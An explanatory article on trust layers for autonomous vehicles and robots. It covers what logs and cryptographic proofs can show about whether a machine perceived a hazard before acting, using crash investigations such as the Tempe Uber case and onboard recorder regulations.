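# Trust layers in autonomous machines and the proof that a machine perceived a hazard before it acted

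## How an autonomous machine senses, decides and acts, and where a trust layer sits

An autonomous machine is a car, drone, ship or robot that uses sensor data to choose its own movements. It repeats a decision loop of sensing, interpreting, planning and acting many times a second. A trust layer is hardware or software beside that loop that records evidence of its steps, checks them before the machine acts, or both. The term comes from industry and has no standard definition.

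Much of the interest in trust layers comes from accidents. When a driverless car hits someone, or brakes hard for no obvious reason, people ask whether it had first perceived a hazard, meaning an object or condition that could cause harm if the machine carried on as planned. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception software had detected something but misclassified the situation, so the planning software began to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was. Finding this out required data that existed inside the machine for a fraction of a second.

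### From echo to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. The car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, fires a pulse that reflects off her and returns about 270 nanoseconds later. The lidar calculates the distance from that delay. (Radar does the same with radio waves, while a camera only collects light.) One sweep of the lidar produces a point cloud, which records thousands of positions where a surface returned an echo. This point cloud is the sensor frame. Some of its points lie on the pedestrian, but the car has not yet identified them as a person.

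The software's next steps vary by maker. Those described here follow Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the published description of an open-source driving system. A neural network takes the point cloud and outputs boxes, each with a position, a shape, a class such as "pedestrian" and a score. The system discards boxes that score below 0.35. Each remaining box is a detection, the system's internal output that something is present at a place and time. The default network covers 76.8 metres in each direction and divides that space into cells 32 cm wide, so a pedestrian is only a cell or two across. Autoware also has an optional short-range network, with cells half that width, for small objects nearby.

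A tracker matches detections from successive frames, gives the pedestrian an ID and estimates her velocity. The result is a track, a series of detections that the system treats as one moving object. Autoware's tracker publishes its list of tracks ten times a second, and the car travels 1.4 metres between lists. The tracker extrapolates every position to the moment of publication, and does so even when a detector's result is missing. This is sensible engineering, since a failed frame does not mean the pedestrian has gone, but it means that her entry in a list does not show that any sensor registered her at that moment.

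A prediction module then predicts how each tracked object will move along the lanes of a digital map and sends the predictions to the planner. The planner also receives the state of the traffic lights, a map of blind spots from which something might emerge, and the raw obstacle points that remain after filters remove the road surface. Autoware describes these points as "more primitive than detected objects". A planner can brake for a cluster of them even if no detector has labelled it a pedestrian.

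The planner outputs a trajectory, a list of future positions with a speed for each. A controller converts the trajectory into a deceleration request, the brake unit converts the request into pressure, and the wheels slow down. Wheel-speed sensors measure the slowing, and their readings are used in the next cycle of the loop.

Whether all this happens soon enough is a matter of arithmetic. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives a conservative formula for the distance a machine needs:

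$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

Here $v$ is speed, $\tau$ the delay between sensing and control, $a$ the available braking and $m$ a safety margin. If we assume a half-second delay, braking of 7 m/s² and a 2-metre margin, the car needs about 23 metres. The pedestrian is 40 metres away, so the car can detect her roughly 1.2 seconds late and still stop short of her. A record whose timing is off by a second is therefore close to useless in a case like this.

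Many car sensors process their own signals and send a central computer a list of detected objects instead of raw echoes. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), an international standard for this interface, covers potentially moving objects, road objects, static objects and free space, and companion standards cover less processed data. The interface's scope, as given by BSI, the British standards body, excludes raw data. A recorder connected to the interface therefore collects the sensor software's interpretation of the scene, and the raw signal may never leave the sensor.

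### Modular and end-to-end designs

Autoware is a modular system whose separate programs exchange messages in fixed formats. The ROS package *autoware_perception_msgs* defines formats including DetectedObject, TrackedObject and PredictedObject. These messages help anyone reconstructing an accident, because they list the objects the system detected between the lidar reading and the braking command, so an investigator can check whether a pedestrian was on the list. The list can be wrong, and Yang and colleagues stress that an early error alters the inputs of every later stage. But an engineer who has the messages has a fair chance of finding the stage where the error began.

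An end-to-end system is a neural network that maps sensor data to driving or movement without a required list of detected objects in between. Or writes such a system as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_{\le t}, g)$$

which means that the model draws the action $a_t$ from a learned policy $\pi_\theta$, given all its observations so far, $o_{\le t}$, and a goal, $g$. No term in the formula stands for a pedestrian. Sifakis and Harel, two computer scientists, trace the appeal of these designs to the technical difficulty of the model-based alternative. They add that the makers of autonomous vehicles, unlike the aerospace and rail industries, have not followed a "safety by design" approach.

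The contrast is less clear in practice than in the definitions, because a maker can also train an end-to-end network to produce an object list for a display or a log. The braking need not depend on that list. If both are outputs of one network, the car could brake when the list is empty or drive on when it includes a pedestrian. Spoken or written explanations raise the same problem. *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* (Daws, 2026) reports on a system that lets driverless cars explain their decisions in real time. An explanation is useful to a passenger, but it is also just an output, and somebody still has to show that it matches what caused the car to brake.

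### What vendors mean by a trust layer

FORT Robotics (2026), a Philadelphia company that calls itself "the Trust Layer for physical AI", uses the phrase for safety controls. Its products let a person operate a machine remotely and let the machine respond to its surroundings. Since June 2026 they have also used sensors outside the robot, such as cameras mounted on a building, to adjust its behavior. Demaitre (2026), in *FORT Robotics to take safety stack public via SPAC merger*, reports that the platform has a Safety Integrity Level 3 certificate under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, and that the company sells a wearable wireless emergency stop. Such certificates concern how dependably a safety function works when needed, so they are not evidence of what a robot perceived at a particular time. NVIDIA (2026), FORT's partner in the June launch, likewise promises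 a "single common safety architecture" for machines that sense, decide and act.

Inference Labs uses nearly the same name for a different product. *Inference Network* describes the company's product as a "cryptographic trust layer" and gives the tagline "Auditable Autonomy". The product is a mathematical proof attached to a model's output, and it includes no emergency stop. According to the company, the proof attests that the declared model produced the output and that nobody tampered with the computation, while keeping the model's internals and inputs private. The company counted more than 300 million such proofs by December 2025 but did not say how many involved machines that move.

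*What Happens When AI at Airports Fails?*, an Entrepreneur Middle East article that draws on a white paper by Inference Labs, gives auditable autonomy a wider meaning. It uses the term for the idea that every AI decision should carry a cryptographic proof that it followed approved policies and that nobody interfered with it. The article opens with an autonomous luggage loader hitting a Boeing 777 and later promises "actual proof that the model made the right call". That is much more than the company's own list covers. The declared model can run correctly and still give the wrong answer, so the proof is just as valid when the model misses a pedestrian as when it detects one.

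Hive is the vendor that aims most directly at perception, and it states its promise in the title *Prove what the machine perceived, decided, and did*. Its software signs a chain of receipts from the sensor input to the action. Hive lists "hardware feed integration" as a pilot item, so the connection to real sensors, which is needed to prove what the machine perceived, is the less finished part.

The definition given at the start covers Hive's receipts, Inference Labs' proofs, and any device that examines evidence before it lets a machine move. It excludes a plain emergency stop, which produces no receipt or proof and examines no evidence. On this reading, the layer is supposed to deliver auditable autonomy, which means an outsider can check what the machine did and what data it used without relying on the maker's word.

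### Recording and blocking

A layer that only records runs alongside the control loop. Hive's *Provable Machines* describes this placement as "Sidecar to the control loop. Never in it." Each receipt takes about 70 milliseconds, and the machine does not wait for it. The layer builds up a perception record, which stores data about what the sensors received and how the system interpreted it. A recorder crash affects this evidence but does not stop the car from braking.

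A blocking layer sits in the path of the command. In Or's scheme, a checker receives the proposed action, the machine's estimate of the world, the constraints in force and evidence about how reliable the estimate is. It can authorise the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or call a human. Or, who heads a company called STATE16, gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, which by the formula above needs 0.95 metres to stop. If something blocks part of the robot's view and it can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the checker should refuse the movement, however confident the model is. The scheme also keeps all these items as an audit trail, so a blocking layer can record as well. Reichwein (2026), in *Software Begs…Hardware Enforces*, promotes his company's "Black Box" as doing both, halting unauthorised actions before they execute and keeping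 a signed record.

A checker that can block a command also delays it. If Hive's 70 milliseconds were added to the path of the car's brake command, the car would travel almost another metre before it began to slow. Refusing to let the car brake may also be the most dangerous thing the checker can do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour surrounding AI with simpler guards that engineers can understand thoroughly, but they concede that a guard on a self-driving car is hard to build without AI to perceive the other vehicles. A guard that relies on AI may miss the same pedestrian as the system it guards.

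### The cryptographic tools

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. SHA-256, the function Hive uses, reduces a camera frame of any size to 256 bits, and altering a single pixel produces a different hash. A machine can share the hash and keep the video. Anyone who later obtains the video can recompute its hash and check whether it matches the one shared earlier, but no one can recover a lost video from its hash.

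A digital signature shows which key holder signed a piece of data and that it has not changed since. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature does not show whether the data were true when signed. In a public demonstration run by Hive, anyone can submit a navigation step and get back a signed response. The signature is genuine, but the contents are whatever the sender typed. Hive's system grades such a submission "self_attested" and answers "hold".

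Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which device or software produced a result. The signing key sits in a protected part of the processor that the machine's ordinary software cannot reach. Volm Network's *The Proof Layer* proposes using attestation in robots to show that the company's program runs inside such a protected area. Symbiotic, a blockchain firm, goes further, saying that robots equipped this way "cannot produce corrupted claims". This is too strong, because the hardware protects data only once they are inside the processor. It does not prevent spoofing, which means feeding a sensor a false physical signal, such as holding a photograph up to a camera lens.

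A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct, made without revealing its private inputs. In Volm's example, a robot proves the statement "I detected 15 objects in this video stream" without sharing the video. The verifier learns that the agreed program returns 15 for that video, but not how many objects were in the room. Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, raises a general form of this objection to his own project, asking how cryptography could prove anything about the physical world when it relates one number to another. The centre's answer, in *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, is to use attestation to bind data to their source and build zero-knowledge proofs on top, so what the proofs establish about the physical world depends on how good the binding is.

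### Who asks for the proof

Investigators want to know the sequence of frames, detections and commands, and when each occurred. They also want the sensor data so they can test other explanations. An injured person has a narrower question, whether the machine detected her in time to avoid her, but she usually starts with no data, while the other side has the logs. Hive calls the manufacturer's own telemetry "a document written by the defendant", which is a sales line but a fair description of the problem.

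Makers need to find the faulty stage and fix it. They would also like to defend themselves without revealing the model, which is much of the commercial case for zero-knowledge proofs. A warehouse operator that runs robots from several makers wants to know whose machine was at fault, using a record that none of them controls.

Insurers face the question when setting the premium and again when deciding who pays. According to Entrepreneur Middle East, insurers and airport authorities often have no trustworthy way to reconstruct an incident. Hive claims that nobody will insure a fleet of 10,000 humanoid robots based on self-kept logs. Both statements come directly or indirectly from companies selling a remedy, and neither company names an insurer that has refused cover.

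Regulators care less about one collision than about whether it will happen again across a fleet and whether the maker met its duties. The underlying reason is that without transparency nobody can work out who is responsible when an autonomous system fails, according to a Robohub article about P7001, a transparency standard that the engineers' association IEEE was then developing. Yang and colleagues add that accountability for machines with bodies has to settle liability for harm to people and property, whereas digital systems mostly raise questions of harm through information.

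The last party is other machines. Symbiotic describes nearby robots and sensors cross-checking one another's claims, like independent witnesses. A robot about to enter an aisle that another robot has reported clear has to determine whether to rely on that report before it reaches the corner, whereas a court can wait a year for an expert to replay the sensor data.

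## What it means to perceive a hazard before acting

An investigator, an insurer and a second robot may all ask whether a machine perceived a hazard before it acted. The question bundles five claims together, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next. For a car that braked near a pedestrian, they are:

1. The signal claim: something physical from the pedestrian, such as a laser echo or reflected light, reached a working sensor.
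2. The object claim: from that signal, the system produced an output that something was at her position, even if it gave the thing the wrong label.
3. The danger claim: the system marked that object as a reason to change its plan, for instance because their predicted paths crossed.
4. The timing claim: it did so before it chose to brake.
5. The difference claim: without that mark, it would have done something else.

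Write $t_s$, $t_o$ and $t_d$ for the moments when the signal arrived, the object output appeared and the danger mark appeared, and $t_c$ for the moment when the system chose its action. The first four claims together amount to

$$t_s \le t_o \le t_d < t_c$$

The difference claim is not part of this line because it concerns a run that never happened. Engineers have to test it by experiment, for example by replaying the data with the pedestrian removed.

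The object claim deliberately requires little. *The missing link* (2021), which deals with safety arguments for perception software, defines a misperception as a frame in which the output $y$ differs from the correct answer $T(x)$ for the sensor input $x$. Whether an output is a misperception therefore depends on the task $T$. Labelling a pedestrian "vehicle" is correct if the task is to report whether something is there, but a misperception if the task is to name it. An end-to-end system may brake for the pedestrian without producing any output that fits the object claim.

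The danger claim concerns how the system marked an object, which can differ from how it should have marked it. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) provides a standard for how it should have. An object is relevant to perception if minimum rules of safe behaviour require an action because of it. A pedestrian can meet that standard even when the car's software classifies her as part of the background.

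### Where the claims come apart

On 3 March 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E ran into a stopped Hyundai on a Philadelphia motorway at about 117 km/h, and two people died. The Ford's hands-free mode was steering and holding the speed, while the driver was supposed to watch the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, includes a forward-camera image from one second before impact. It shows the Hyundai about 30 metres ahead. The driving module's log entry for the same moment is "No vehicle". So the signal claim holds, and the object claim very probably fails. (Only "very probably", because the module logs just the vehicle ahead in the Ford's own lane, although the car's systems track several objects.)

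The Hyundai first appears in the log 0.4 seconds before impact, as a stationary vehicle 15 metres away with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Emergency braking required a 5, and the system never requested it. It did request a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, because warnings had no confidence threshold. Since the same object qualified for a warning but not for braking, anyone who claims the system marked it as dangerous has to say which action that mark was meant to justify.

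Waymo's driverless cars provide a clearer example of a machine perceiving an object without recognizing the danger. In May 2024 one of them detected a wooden utility pole but hit it while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) lists the conditions under which its software could hit a pole, and one is that the perception system gave the pole too low a damage score.

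A wrong prediction can have the same effect as a wrong score. A document in the recall files of NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, describes a Cruise car that ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco in March 2023. The car had perceived both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out. Then the rear section hid the front one, and the software predicted the bus's movement from the expected movement of the hidden section. The bus slowed, and the command to brake came too late.

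The last two claims can fail even when the signal, object and danger claims hold. A car might start braking for a red light and, half a second later, mark a pedestrian on the crossing as a danger. The timing claim then fails because the braking came first. If the software marks her first, but the car then brakes for the light exactly as it would have at an empty crossing, the timing claim holds and the difference claim fails. In a third case, either the light or the pedestrian alone would have been enough to stop the car. Removing just one of them changes nothing, but it would be odd to conclude that the car braked for no reason, so a replay test has to allow for such backups.

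### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental Uber driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she spent about a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing one. It also contains an unusually detailed timeline of what the software was doing, which investigators built from a playback of the sensor data that Uber supplied.

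| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
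| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software predicted that she would stand still or travel along a lane. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical companion to the main report, explains why. The software predicted each object's path by combining its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, with a goal based on its class. A vehicle in a lane had the goal of driving along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

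Whenever the software changed her classification, it stopped using her tracking history and so lost the evidence that she was crossing. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software used the goal attached to that label and predicted that she would travel along the lane. It could have predicted a crossing from her observed speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. It also had no goal it could assign her for crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

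At 1.5 seconds the software planned to pass her on the right. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane for that, and the situation had become what Uber defined as an emergency, one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system did nothing for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began.

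After the one-second delay, the system would brake up to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. By then braking could not prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Rough arithmetic from the logged speeds suggests that it was already too late when the delay began, because the car was about 22 metres from her and needed about 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s².

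The signal claim held from 5.6 seconds before impact, when the radar detected her about 107 metres away. She becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about 2 seconds before impact, so an investigator who had only the video would have dated the first signal more than three seconds too late. Uber later ran the crash data through newer software and said this version would have classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and prevented the crash. That is the company's own simulation, but the rest of the record also indicates that the fault was downstream of the sensors.

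The object claim was also true by a low standard, because the software detected something at the woman's position throughout. It never classified her correctly, and for prediction it treated her as a series of new objects.

The claim that the machine had marked the object as a danger was false for about four seconds. It became true with 1.5 seconds left if planning to steer around the object counts as marking it as a danger, or with 1.2 seconds left if only an emergency counts.

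The timing claim depends on which action we mean. The speeds in the table fall after the first detection because the car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, although anybody shown only the detections and the speeds would think it was braking for her. The system made the plan to turn 3.6 seconds before impact, when it still predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. Both the timing claim and the difference claim fail for this slowdown. The timing claim holds for the emergency plan, which the system made 0.2 seconds before impact, a full second after the software had recognised the emergency.

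Recognising her as a danger changed the system's plans. It led to the attempt to pass on the right, the one-second delay, the alert and the final slowdown plan. It is unknown whether it also changed the car's motion. The NTSB notes that, because of a small communication delay, the data do not show whether the final slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel.

### A phantom, a lucky escape and a helicopter

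Suppose a car's detector misses a pedestrian, but a shadow lies across the road just in front of her. The detector outputs a box around the shadow, the planner treats the box as an obstacle, and the car brakes without having detected the pedestrian. Drivers call braking for a nonexistent obstacle phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 reported incidents in Teslas, which typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many of the complaints mention shadows on sunny roads. NHTSA identified no collisions in those incidents, but its *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 24 crashes among 347 reports that may involve false braking by Daimler trucks.

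In the imaginary car's log, the sensor frame contains echoes from a pedestrian, and a detection, a danger mark and a brake command follow in the right order. A reader who checks the claims one at a time will find that each one holds, even though the shadow, not the pedestrian's signal, led to the detection, the danger mark and the braking. This is why the object claim includes the words "from that signal". An output is about the pedestrian only if her echoes or her pixels helped to produce it.

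The obvious first check is whether the logged object was where the hazard was. The Philadelphia log shows a vehicle 71 metres ahead two seconds before impact, when the stopped Hyundai was about 64 metres away. Those distances are close enough to confuse the two vehicles, but the logged one was moving and was more than four metres to the right. The NTSB concluded that it was probably another car that had just swerved around the Hyundai.

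Agreement between sensors or software modules is limited evidence that they are right, because several modules can be wrong in the same way. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) gives an example with five processors in a ring, each checking the next. The pattern of passes and failures identifies a single faulty processor, but if two are faulty, different pairs can produce the same pattern, so the checks alone may not show which pair is faulty.

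A car can avoid a hazard it never perceived. For example, if its detector misses a pedestrian crossing in front of a queue of traffic, she may still reach the far kerb unharmed because the car was already slowing for the queue. Waymo's recall shows that this can happen in practice. The last condition it listed for hitting a pole was that there was nothing else nearby "that the ADS would react to and avoid" (ADS stands for automated driving system). A car parked beside the pole might therefore have prevented the collision, because the ADS would have been avoiding the parked car. In the Tempe crash, slowing for a planned right turn reduced the impact speed by about 9 km/h.

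Safety engineers have a good reason to ignore such near misses. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which links perception errors to failures of the whole vehicle, counts an error as safety-relevant if and only if it changes the planner's safety decision. The missed pedestrian therefore does not count, because the car braked enough without detecting her. This definition makes sense for estimating how often cars will crash, but it gives the wrong answer about whether the car perceived her, and the same detector may miss the next pedestrian on an empty road.

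In the third case, a Royal Navy vessel on an early autonomy trial was crossing the Solent, the strait between the Isle of Wight and the English mainland, at speed on a clear day and in empty water. Ben Keith, a former Royal Navy captain, describes the incident in *Trustworthy AI*, an article for Frazer-Nash, the engineering consultancy where he works. The vessel stopped dead, alarming the people on board, and a coastguard helicopter flew past the bow at 100 knots and 100 feet. The helicopter was broadcasting on AIS, the radio system ships use to report their position and speed, and the vessel's software had treated it as a very fast ship.

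All five claims about the pedestrian also seem to hold for the helicopter in the Solent. Its signal reached a receiver, and the software put an object at the right spot on the map, marked it as a danger and then stopped the boat. The water was empty, so without the broadcast there would have been nothing to stop for. But there was no hazard, because a helicopter 30 metres up was not going to collide with the boat. Nobody can perceive a hazard that is not there, just as nobody can know something that is false. The five claims therefore rest on a further fact, that the danger was real, and the evidence for it has to come from outside the machine's own interpretation. In the Solent, a person looking up could have seen that the helicopter was too high to hit the boat.

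Keith thinks stopping was probably the correct response to an unknown craft crossing the bow at 100 knots. But he worries that a right action based on a wrong reading is "more insidious" than an obvious mistake, which someone will notice and correct.

### A worked example at 50 km/h

Return to the car at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and put the pedestrian 30 metres ahead. The lidar captures a frame with her in it at 0 seconds. Detection comes at 0.12 seconds, the brake command at 0.30, and from 0.50 the car slows at 7 m/s². The distance it needs is

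$$13.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 \text{ metres}$$

so it stops with about 9 metres to spare. Now let everything after the capture happen one second later. The car covers 20.8 metres before it starts to slow, which leaves 9.2 metres for braking, and it reaches her at

$$\sqrt{13.9^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 9.2} \approx 8.0 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 29 km/h.

| Log entry | Prompt run | Distance left | Late run | Distance left |
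|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame captured | 0 s | 30.0 m | 0 s | 30.0 m |
| Detection | 0.12 s | 28.3 m | 1.12 s | 14.4 m |
| Brake command | 0.30 s | 25.8 m | 1.30 s | 11.9 m |
| Braking begins | 0.50 s | 23.1 m | 1.50 s | 9.2 m |
| Outcome | 2.48 s | Stops 9.3 m short | 2.34 s | Hits her at 29 km/h |

The entry for the captured frame supports the signal claim only if the frame itself was kept and someone can find her echoes in it. A timestamp alone shows only that the lidar was running. The detection entry supports the object claim if it includes a position to compare with hers.

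Neither the detection entry nor the command entry shows that the car judged the object dangerous. A car in a city constantly detects lamp posts, parked vans and people on the pavement, and it brakes for hardly any of them. To show that it perceived a danger, the log would need another entry between detection and command, such as a predicted collision with that object. Inferring this judgment from the braking can lead to mistakes, as the shadow and the right turn in Tempe show.

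The brake command is the best evidence for the timing claim, but it is indirect. A command at 0.30 seconds shows only that the system chose to brake by then. If the planner collected its list of objects at 0.10 seconds and spent the next 0.20 seconds calculating, the pedestrian was not on the list, and her detection at 0.12 seconds came too late to affect the choice. To rule this out, the log must record which objects the planner used. Detection and command are also only 0.18 seconds apart, so if the clocks in the perception computer and the brake controller differ by 0.20 seconds, the log could show the two events in the wrong order.

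The last entry, the start of braking, confirms that the command reached the wheels. No entry supports the difference claim, because the log would look the same if the car had been braking for a red light behind her.

Events in the late run happen in the same order as in the prompt run, so the log supports exactly the same claims, and a lawyer could truthfully say that the car detected the pedestrian before it braked. Whether it detected her in time is a separate question. To stop short of her, the car had to start braking within 1.17 seconds of the capture. It started two thirds of a second before that limit in the prompt run and one third of a second after it in the late run.

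In both runs, the car also issues the command 0.18 seconds after detection and starts braking 0.38 seconds after detection. If the log began with the detection, the late run would look as if the car had reacted at once to somebody who stepped out 14 metres ahead. Only the captured frame, which already shows her at 30 metres, reveals that the car lost a second.

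## What onboard recorders store and what regulations require

In the late run, only the captured frame shows the lost second, so an investigator needs a recorder that kept that frame. Most new cars in Europe and the United States carry an event data recorder (EDR), which stores vehicle motion and control data around a crash but no frames.

### The ordinary crash recorder

An EDR is usually part of the airbag controller. It writes readings into a short temporary memory and continually overwrites the oldest ones. UN Regulation No. 160, the international EDR rule, calls this process "capture". When an event such as a collision triggers it, the recorder copies the last few seconds into permanent memory and adds data from the impact. The stored file typically contains speed, accelerator position, brake use, the change in velocity during the crash, seat-belt status, when each airbag fired, and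 whether systems such as anti-lock brakes were active. The data covered by Regulation No. 160 do not include the location, date, time, or any information about who was driving.

American rules long required five seconds of pre-crash readings, taken twice a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, which for a car at 50 km/h means a reading every 1.4 metres instead of every 6.9. A later rule in the Federal Register (2026) phases in the change over four years from September 2028, covering a quarter of each manufacturer's applicable vehicles in the first year.

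More readings of the same quantities would still not show what the car perceived. For the late run, an EDR would record a steady 50 km/h, then the brake, then a falling speed. It would record the same curve for a car braking at a red light. The curve sets a latest possible time for the decision to brake, which helps with the timing claim, but it doesn't show what the car detected or why it braked.

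There may not even be a curve. The usual trigger is a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, which works out at

$$\frac{8/3.6}{0.15} \approx 14.8 \text{ m/s}^2$$

That is about one and a half times the hardest braking a road car can manage on a dry surface, so braking alone never triggers the recorder. Hitting a pedestrian may not trigger it either, because a two-tonne car that strikes a 75 kg person at 29 km/h and carries her along loses only about 1 km/h. Regulation No. 160 therefore has other triggers, including the activation of a pedestrian-protection device such as a pop-up bonnet, but a car without such a device could hit a pedestrian and store nothing.

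According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database that summarises papers from the UN's vehicle-rule meetings, two trade bodies proposed an addition to the EDR in June 2026: OICA, for carmakers, and CLEPA, for parts suppliers. When automatic emergency braking activates, the EDR would store the time to collision, from 0 to 5 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. This would add some evidence of perception, because a car can calculate the time to collision only if it has detected something and estimated how fast the gap is closing. The value would not show whether the car had detected a pedestrian or a shadow.

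### Flags for the driving software

Regulators wanted a different recorder for cars that drive themselves, called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). OICA presented a first draft of the DSSAD requirements in March 2018. According to a UN framework document quoted in Doherty (2021), the aim was to record data that could "establish the cause of any crash" and identify the status of both the driving system and the driver.

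The intended purpose of the DSSAD then narrowed. In September 2022, GlobalAutoRegs reports, the UN's working party on automated vehicles agreed that it was mainly for monitoring safety and identifying when the automated driving system (ADS) was in control. Others could use the data to settle liability, but that was not the main goal. Recording who was driving takes far less data than explaining why the car crashed.

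UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, shows how little a car is required to record. It covers automated lane keeping, which lets a car drive itself on motorways while the driver does something else. The UN treaty record lists 57 parties. Under paragraph 8.2, the events a car must log include switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting and ending an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision, a severe failure, and the trigger signal for the event data recorder (EDR). Each entry consists of a flag, a reason where one applies, the date and the time. The software version must also be identifiable.

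Most of these entries concern control of the car, so they show whether the human or the machine was driving. The entry for the start of an emergency manoeuvre comes closest to recording perception, because the regulation defines one as a response to an imminent risk of collision. But the regulation also counts any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. A car therefore logs the same flag whether it brakes that hard for a shadow or a person, and the flag doesn't include the position of either.

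The regulation also accepts timestamps accurate only to within one second, which is too coarse to separate the detection and brake command in the worked example, which were 0.18 seconds apart. The log must preserve the order of entries that share a timestamp, but this can't show whether detection came before the brake command, because detection is not one of the entries.

A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes, along with flags to record them. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* describes a clarification that the flag for an aborted lane change applies to the manoeuvre, not the procedure. The procedure starts when the indicator comes on, but the manoeuvre starts only when a wheel reaches the lane marking. A car that signals, detects a motorcycle coming up fast and stays in its lane therefore need not log an abort, so its correct perception of the hazard leaves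 almost no record.

A note in Regulation No. 157 recommends room for 2,500 entries, or roughly six months of use, after which new entries replace the oldest. The entries must survive a crash as severe as those in standard impact tests and remain readable if the car loses power. The regulation also requires protection against manipulation.

### The American logger standard

SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (J3197, 2021) is a recommended practice that carmakers don't have to follow. SAE, the engineers' association that defined the levels of driving automation, points out that without a human driver the automated driving system (ADS) "could be the only witness". The logger therefore supplements the event data recorder (EDR) with data from cameras, lidars and other sensors, in a common format for crash investigators.

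J3197 recommends keeping five seconds of data before the event, as EDRs did then, on the ground that no facts show a longer record would change any crash analysis. In the Tempe crash, the radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so a five-second record would have begun with her already classified as "other" and stationary. Investigators would still have found the later label changes, which mattered most, but they would have dated the first detection at least 0.6 seconds, or about 12 metres of driving, too late. The analysis would have been worse, though its main finding would probably have stood.

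J3197's recording window looks weaker after the crash than before it. J3197 recommends recording impact and rollover sensors for up to 250 milliseconds after the crash, because the crash may destroy sensors or wiring. The driverless taxi in San Francisco began to pull over, with a pedestrian underneath, only after the first impact. A record that ends 250 milliseconds after that impact would miss the decision to pull over.

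### Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

The next generation of rules covers automated driving in general. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026. It adopted two texts because two treaties govern these rules. Countries in the 1958 Agreement recognise one another's vehicle approvals under UN Regulations. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 Agreement, whose global technical regulations take effect through national law. No. 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

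Despite the June vote, No. 185 is still not in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by late January 2027.

Approval under the new rules depends less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety case (its documented argument that the system is safe) and on monitoring after sale. Recorded data are one of the few outside checks on both. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* divides the recorder's contents into time-stamped events and time-series data. Time-stamped events are single entries, as in No. 157, that record when the system goes on or off, when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, or when the car carries out a fallback response. Time-series data are continuous readings of the vehicle's motion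 and information from its sensors around a triggering event.

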